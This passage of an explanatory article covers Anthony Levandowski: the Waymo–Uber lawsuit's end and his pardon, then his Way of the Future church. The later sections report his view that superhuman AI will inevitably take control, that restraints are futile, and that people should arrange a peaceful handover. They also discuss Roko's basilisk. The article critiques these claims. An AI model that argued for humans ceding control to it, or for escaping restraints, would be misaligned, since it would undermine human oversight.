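Like Harris, Lessin doubted the $680 million figure, questioning it in *The Truth About Uber's Otto Deal* while Travis Kalanick was still Uber's chief executive. But the lower figure helps Uber's defence less than it seems to, because most of the fall came from Levandowski's dismissal and a drop in Uber's share price, both after the sale. The amount Uber was prepared to promise in 2016 is a better guide to what it thought it was buying, and that was still more than half a billion dollars, though it depended on milestones.

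### Settlement, conviction and pardon

Uber first called the suit "a baseless attempt to slow down a competitor" (Fortune, 2017). In April 2017 it told the court that its lidar was "fundamentally different" and that work on it had begun before Levandowski arrived. According to Fortune (2017), Uber said its device had four lenses, two for sending light and two for receiving it, while Waymo's had one. It accused Waymo of guessing at the design from a single schematic. This was a substantial answer about the optics, but Harris learned from the redacted questions that Waymo also saw similarities in the spacing and placement of the laser diodes, which the number of lenses does not settle.

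That July Waymo dropped three of its four patent claims, as Marinova reported in *Waymo Dismisses Nearly All of the Patent Claims in Its Lawsuit* (2017). The companies settled in February 2018, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo $245 million in shares, according to Everything-PR's *Uber's Self-Driving Arc* (2017), a page its editors have since updated. Uber also agreed to redesign Fuji to avoid infringing the remaining patent, as the law firm Tucker Ellis (2018) noted.

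The remaining patent, known as 936, covered a circuit that charges and fires a lidar's laser with a single transistor. Harris reported on a challenge to it by Eric Swildens, an engineer at a small cloud-computing start-up. According to IPWatchdog's *Waymo Patent Asserted Against Uber Suffers Setback in Reexamination* (2018), Swildens had no connection to either company but had become interested in whether the patent was valid. In August 2017, he asked the US patent office to re-examine it, and he spent $6,000 of his own money on the challenge.

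In March 2018 an examiner noticed that a redrawn diagram of Waymo's circuit showed current flowing in two directions along one wire, which engineers generally consider impossible. The patent office later rejected all but three of 56 claims. In Slashdot's *Vigilante Engineer Stops Waymo From Patenting Key Lidar Technology*, which reproduces part of the story, Swildens says that every claim in the patent at the time of the lawsuit proved invalid. If so, Uber had redesigned its lidar unnecessarily.

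A court later convicted Levandowski over the trade secrets he took from Google and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Donald Trump pardoned him in 2021.

By then Levandowski was running Pronto, a company he had started in 2018 to automate vehicles in quarries and mines. In March 2026 Kalanick, who ran Uber when it bought Otto, said he was about to acquire Pronto for his new company, Atoms (Fortune, 2026). Pronto has since confirmed the sale, according to InvestMETS's *Pronto 'officially' acquired by Kalanick's Atoms*.

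Uber has invested $100 million in Atoms, which hired Levandowski, although the *Financial Times* estimates that the litigation over him cost Uber close to $350 million. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski* reported that, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources, he is now leading robotaxi work at Atoms. Atoms denies this and says it has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market".

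## The church of artificial intelligence

In 2017, as Waymo's lawsuit against Uber headed for trial, Harris was preparing a long profile of Levandowski and set out to list every company the engineer had been involved with. One was a religious corporation called Way of the Future, which Levandowski had founded in California two years earlier. Its declared aim was to bring about a god based on artificial intelligence and worship it.

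### A search by name and address

California lets anyone search its database of registered corporations, so Harris did not need a public-records request for this. He told MuckRock that public data is rarely in a perfect format or filed in the right place, so he searched for every person and address he could think of, including misspelt versions of the addresses. He used as many databases as possible and cross-referenced the results, many of which led nowhere.

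Harris found the church through Levandowski's lawyer. Lawyers who set up companies for clients often put their office address on the forms, so unrelated companies can share an address. Harris looked for everything the lawyer had founded or registered at the office address, then narrowed the list to companies that involved Levandowski. A shared address proves little by itself, because a search like this also turns up the lawyer's other clients. But the church's filings listed Levandowski as president and chief executive, as Hackett (2017) noted in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI*.

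Harris's profile, *God Is a Bot, and Anthony Levandowski Is His Messenger*, came out in *Backchannel* on 27 September 2017. Most of it was about Levandowski's career, but other outlets focused on the church's stated purpose, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out that "realization" could mean either discovering a god that already exists or building a new one.

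Solon (2017) covered the story in *The Guardian* the next day and credited *Backchannel* with uncovering the filings. Hackett's article in *Fortune* appeared the same day and credited *Wired*. The *Fortune* headline went further than the evidence, because a corporate filing can show an organisation's purpose but not whether its founder worships anything.

### The interview and the tax documents

Levandowski then talked to Harris for three hours, in what Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* called his first public interview since Waymo sued. He refused to discuss the lawsuit. Harris published *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2017, drawing on the interview and on papers the church had sent to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Hackett had written in September that the church had not yet applied for tax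 exemption.

The IRS papers described the church's focus as "the realization, acceptance, and worship" of a godhead developed through computer hardware and software. This settles the ambiguity in the earlier filing, because someone has to build a god of that kind. The church planned to start with workshops and to fund research towards building the godhead. It would also cultivate leaders of the AI industry and recruit members, including "laypersons", according to The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously*.

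Levandowski was the church's Dean and could appoint its board of directors. He said he would take no salary. He was writing a gospel called The Manual, and he expected the church to hold public ceremonies and probably have a building. Lior Ron, his co-founder at Otto, denied any association with the church and said he had been unaware of his supposed role in it.

Levandowski told Harris that he chose a church over a company or a think tank because "the idea needs to spread before the technology". The church's research programme fits this explanation less well. Levandowski believed superhuman AI was certain to arrive, so nobody needed a church to help build it. Paying for research makes sense only if the church could affect what kind of machine arrived, or what that machine thought of the people who had helped.

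### The case for a peaceful handover

Levandowski's argument begins with the prediction that a computer will become smarter than a human. He told Harris that this was "guaranteed to happen", though "not next week or next year", and that almost everyone would dismiss it as science fiction. He talked of something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. No existing scale of intelligence makes that number meaningful, but his argument depends only on a machine that can reliably outwit people.

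He said such a machine would in effect be a god, by which he meant an intelligence so far beyond ours that no other word would do, not a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. The church's website rejected the supernatural altogether. He also thought the machine would have an advantage over the gods of Christianity, Judaism and Islam, because people could talk to it and know that it was listening.

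Levandowski argued that humans control the planet because they are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules, so control would pass to a much smarter machine. He called this the Transition rather than the singularity, the usual term. He said restraining the machine would not work because it would be "stronger than any chains you could put on".

Gizmodo did not accept that it was already too late to avoid this. The comparison with animals leaves out that engineers design computers and choose what to connect them to, whereas no animal designed a human being. Levandowski's conclusion would follow if every possible restraint failed, but he only asserted that they would. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over the related question of whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

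Levandowski thought that if the handover was coming anyway, people should try to make it peaceful. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) quotes this part of the interview at length. He hoped the machine would treat humans as its "beloved elders" and let them keep their rights while it was in charge. He thought it would look after the planet better than people do and would favour those who had helped it gain power. He compared the task to bringing up a gifted child. He said that parents who worry about a child's behaviour don't lock the child up, and that a machine people had treated with hostility was unlikely to be friendly once it was stronger than they were.

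The church's own website described a milder transition, from people being in charge to "people + 'machines'", according to HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*. Humans would still share control in that version, whereas in the interview Levandowski imagined the machine in charge and humans depending on its goodwill.

Levandowski illustrated that dependence by asking Harris, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" People feed, groom and entertain their pets and take them to the vet, he said, but they treat an animal that bites and barks very differently. A Gizmodo writer preferred to be neither. Levandowski warned against taking the analogy too far, and it works against him when extended. Farmers slaughter even docile cattle because people want beef. If humans stood in the same relation to a superhuman machine, their fate would depend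 on what the machine wanted.

### From intelligence to worship

This argument doesn't require a religion. People already defer to experts such as surgeons and pilots without worshipping them. A machine's greater intelligence might justify taking its advice, and its greater power might justify caution, but worship would help only if the machine cared about being worshipped.

In the article, Harris filled a gap in Levandowski's reasoning by writing that the only way to influence a deity is "through prayer and worship". He was explaining Levandowski's position, and there is no reason to read the statement as his own belief. He later described the plan to MuckRock as "eye-opening stuff", but he gave no opinion in that interview on whether superhuman AI is likely or dangerous, and his decision to write about the church does not reveal one.

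Gizmodo used the comparison with a child to criticize the same link. Parents encourage a difficult child, set reasonable boundaries and get expert help if they need it, but they don't offer the child undying devotion in the hope of avoiding tantrums. Levandowski could answer that no boundary would restrain an AI. Even so, the useful part of his proposal would be the AI's upbringing, which engineers could work on without a church.

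The European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* asks how anyone can pray to a god that does not exist yet. Levandowski seems to have expected the machine to learn about its supporters later, since he wanted it to know "who helped it get along".

This resembles Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong that Epstein discusses alongside the church in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. A future machine wants to have existed as early as possible so that it could do more good, so it tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. Levandowski mostly talked about favour, and the basilisk is about punishment, but both ideas depend on the machine treating people according to what they did before it existed. Once it exists, though, neither rewards nor punishments can make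 it arrive sooner. It would need another reason to hand them out, such as gratitude, which it would have only if its makers had managed to instil it.

### Doubts about his sincerity

Many readers wondered whether Levandowski was serious. Josh Crandall, an analyst at Netpop Research, suggested in TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* that the church might be "a diversionary tactic" to complicate the lawsuit. Gizmodo suspected something similar, and also wondered whether Levandowski saw the church as a way to return to AI without persuading an employer to take a risk on him.

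The dates suggest that Levandowski did not found the church as a diversion. He set it up in September 2015, while he still worked for Google, three months before the downloads that Waymo complained of and well over a year before Waymo sued. But he kept quiet about it until Harris found the filings, and even if he was sincere about the church, he may well have welcomed a chance in November 2017 to talk about something other than trade secrets.

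Harris reported that Levandowski was "absolutely clear" that making it a church was not a prank. The September profile also quoted an engineer who had worked with Levandowski and remembered him talking about robots taking over the world "in a military sense" and about starting a new country on an island. This suggests his interest in machines taking charge began before the lawsuit. However, the account comes from one unnamed colleague, and a military takeover is very different from the serene transition Levandowski described to Harris.

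The New Republic concluded that only Levandowski knew whether he believed he could create such a god. It added that even if the church were an elaborate tax scam, it could still be a religion, since people sincerely believe in Scientology. The church held $175,172 when it closed, so any tax scam would have been small for someone who had made a fortune from self-driving cars.

### Old gods and new ones

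Other critics took Levandowski at his word and found his ideas familiar. Patheos, a religion website, called the church a technological version of animism and a textbook case of idolatry, in which people make a god, become afraid of it and then try to placate it. This is a fair description of the worship, but it doesn't address Levandowski's prediction that a computer would act on its makers, which a carved idol can't do.

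The New Republic attributed Silicon Valley's religious hopes, including Levandowski's, to the usual fear of death and desire for salvation. That explanation fits people who want to live for ever better than it fits Way of the Future. As the European Academy of Religion and Society observed, the church offered no hope of eternal bliss, only a chance of stopping AI from making life on earth a hell. The church also lacked rituals and a moral framework for daily life, and the academy's writer likened its god to the petty, easily offended deities of pagan Europe.

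Scholars of religion were more open-minded. Robert Cummings Neville of Boston University told TechNewsWorld that nothing in principle prevents AI from having a part in religion, but he could not tell whether the church meant to worship AI or use it to model God. Brian C. Wilson, a historian of American religion, compared it with the hope in the 1950s that UFOs might bring enlightenment. The church apparently had no members except its Dean, but Wilson pointed out that "new religions have started with less".

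The closest fictional match in the University of Chicago essay is E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Its characters live underground, where a vast machine supplies everything they need, and they come to worship it and revere its instruction manual. They demand the new religion themselves, as the machine has no mind and never asks for devotion. This makes the story a useful reply to Levandowski, who treated the handover as something that would simply happen to people.

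Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, used the church as an example of how computing culture keeps recycling religious patterns, which he argues humans developed to cope with anxiety about death and the future. He tried repeatedly to reach Levandowski between 2018 and 2021 but never got a reply, so he had to quote the *Wired* interview for Levandowski's beliefs. Most of the other commentary also depends on that interview, so it adds little evidence of what Levandowski believed beyond what he told Harris in those three hours.

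### Closure and revival

By July 2019, the church's website no longer mentioned a god, according to HillFaith. Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, a few weeks before his pardon, and the news came out in February 2021. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) traced the story back to 2017 reporting in *Wired*. Levandowski gave all the church's money to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and Business Insider reported the amount. The church's balance had not changed since 2017, so it probably did little of the research or recruiting it had described to the IRS.

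Futurism reported that after closing the church, he still held its founding principles and thought that genuinely intelligent AI would benefit society if people built it carefully enough.

In November 2023 Levandowski announced on Bloomberg's programme *AI IRL* that he was reviving the church. Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) described its new purpose as helping people understand AI more deeply, a more modest aim than building a god. Levandowski still used religious language, talking of things that could see and know everything and might guide people as God would. He also said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a record of new religious movements, repeated the figure that December, but it is Levandowski's own count.
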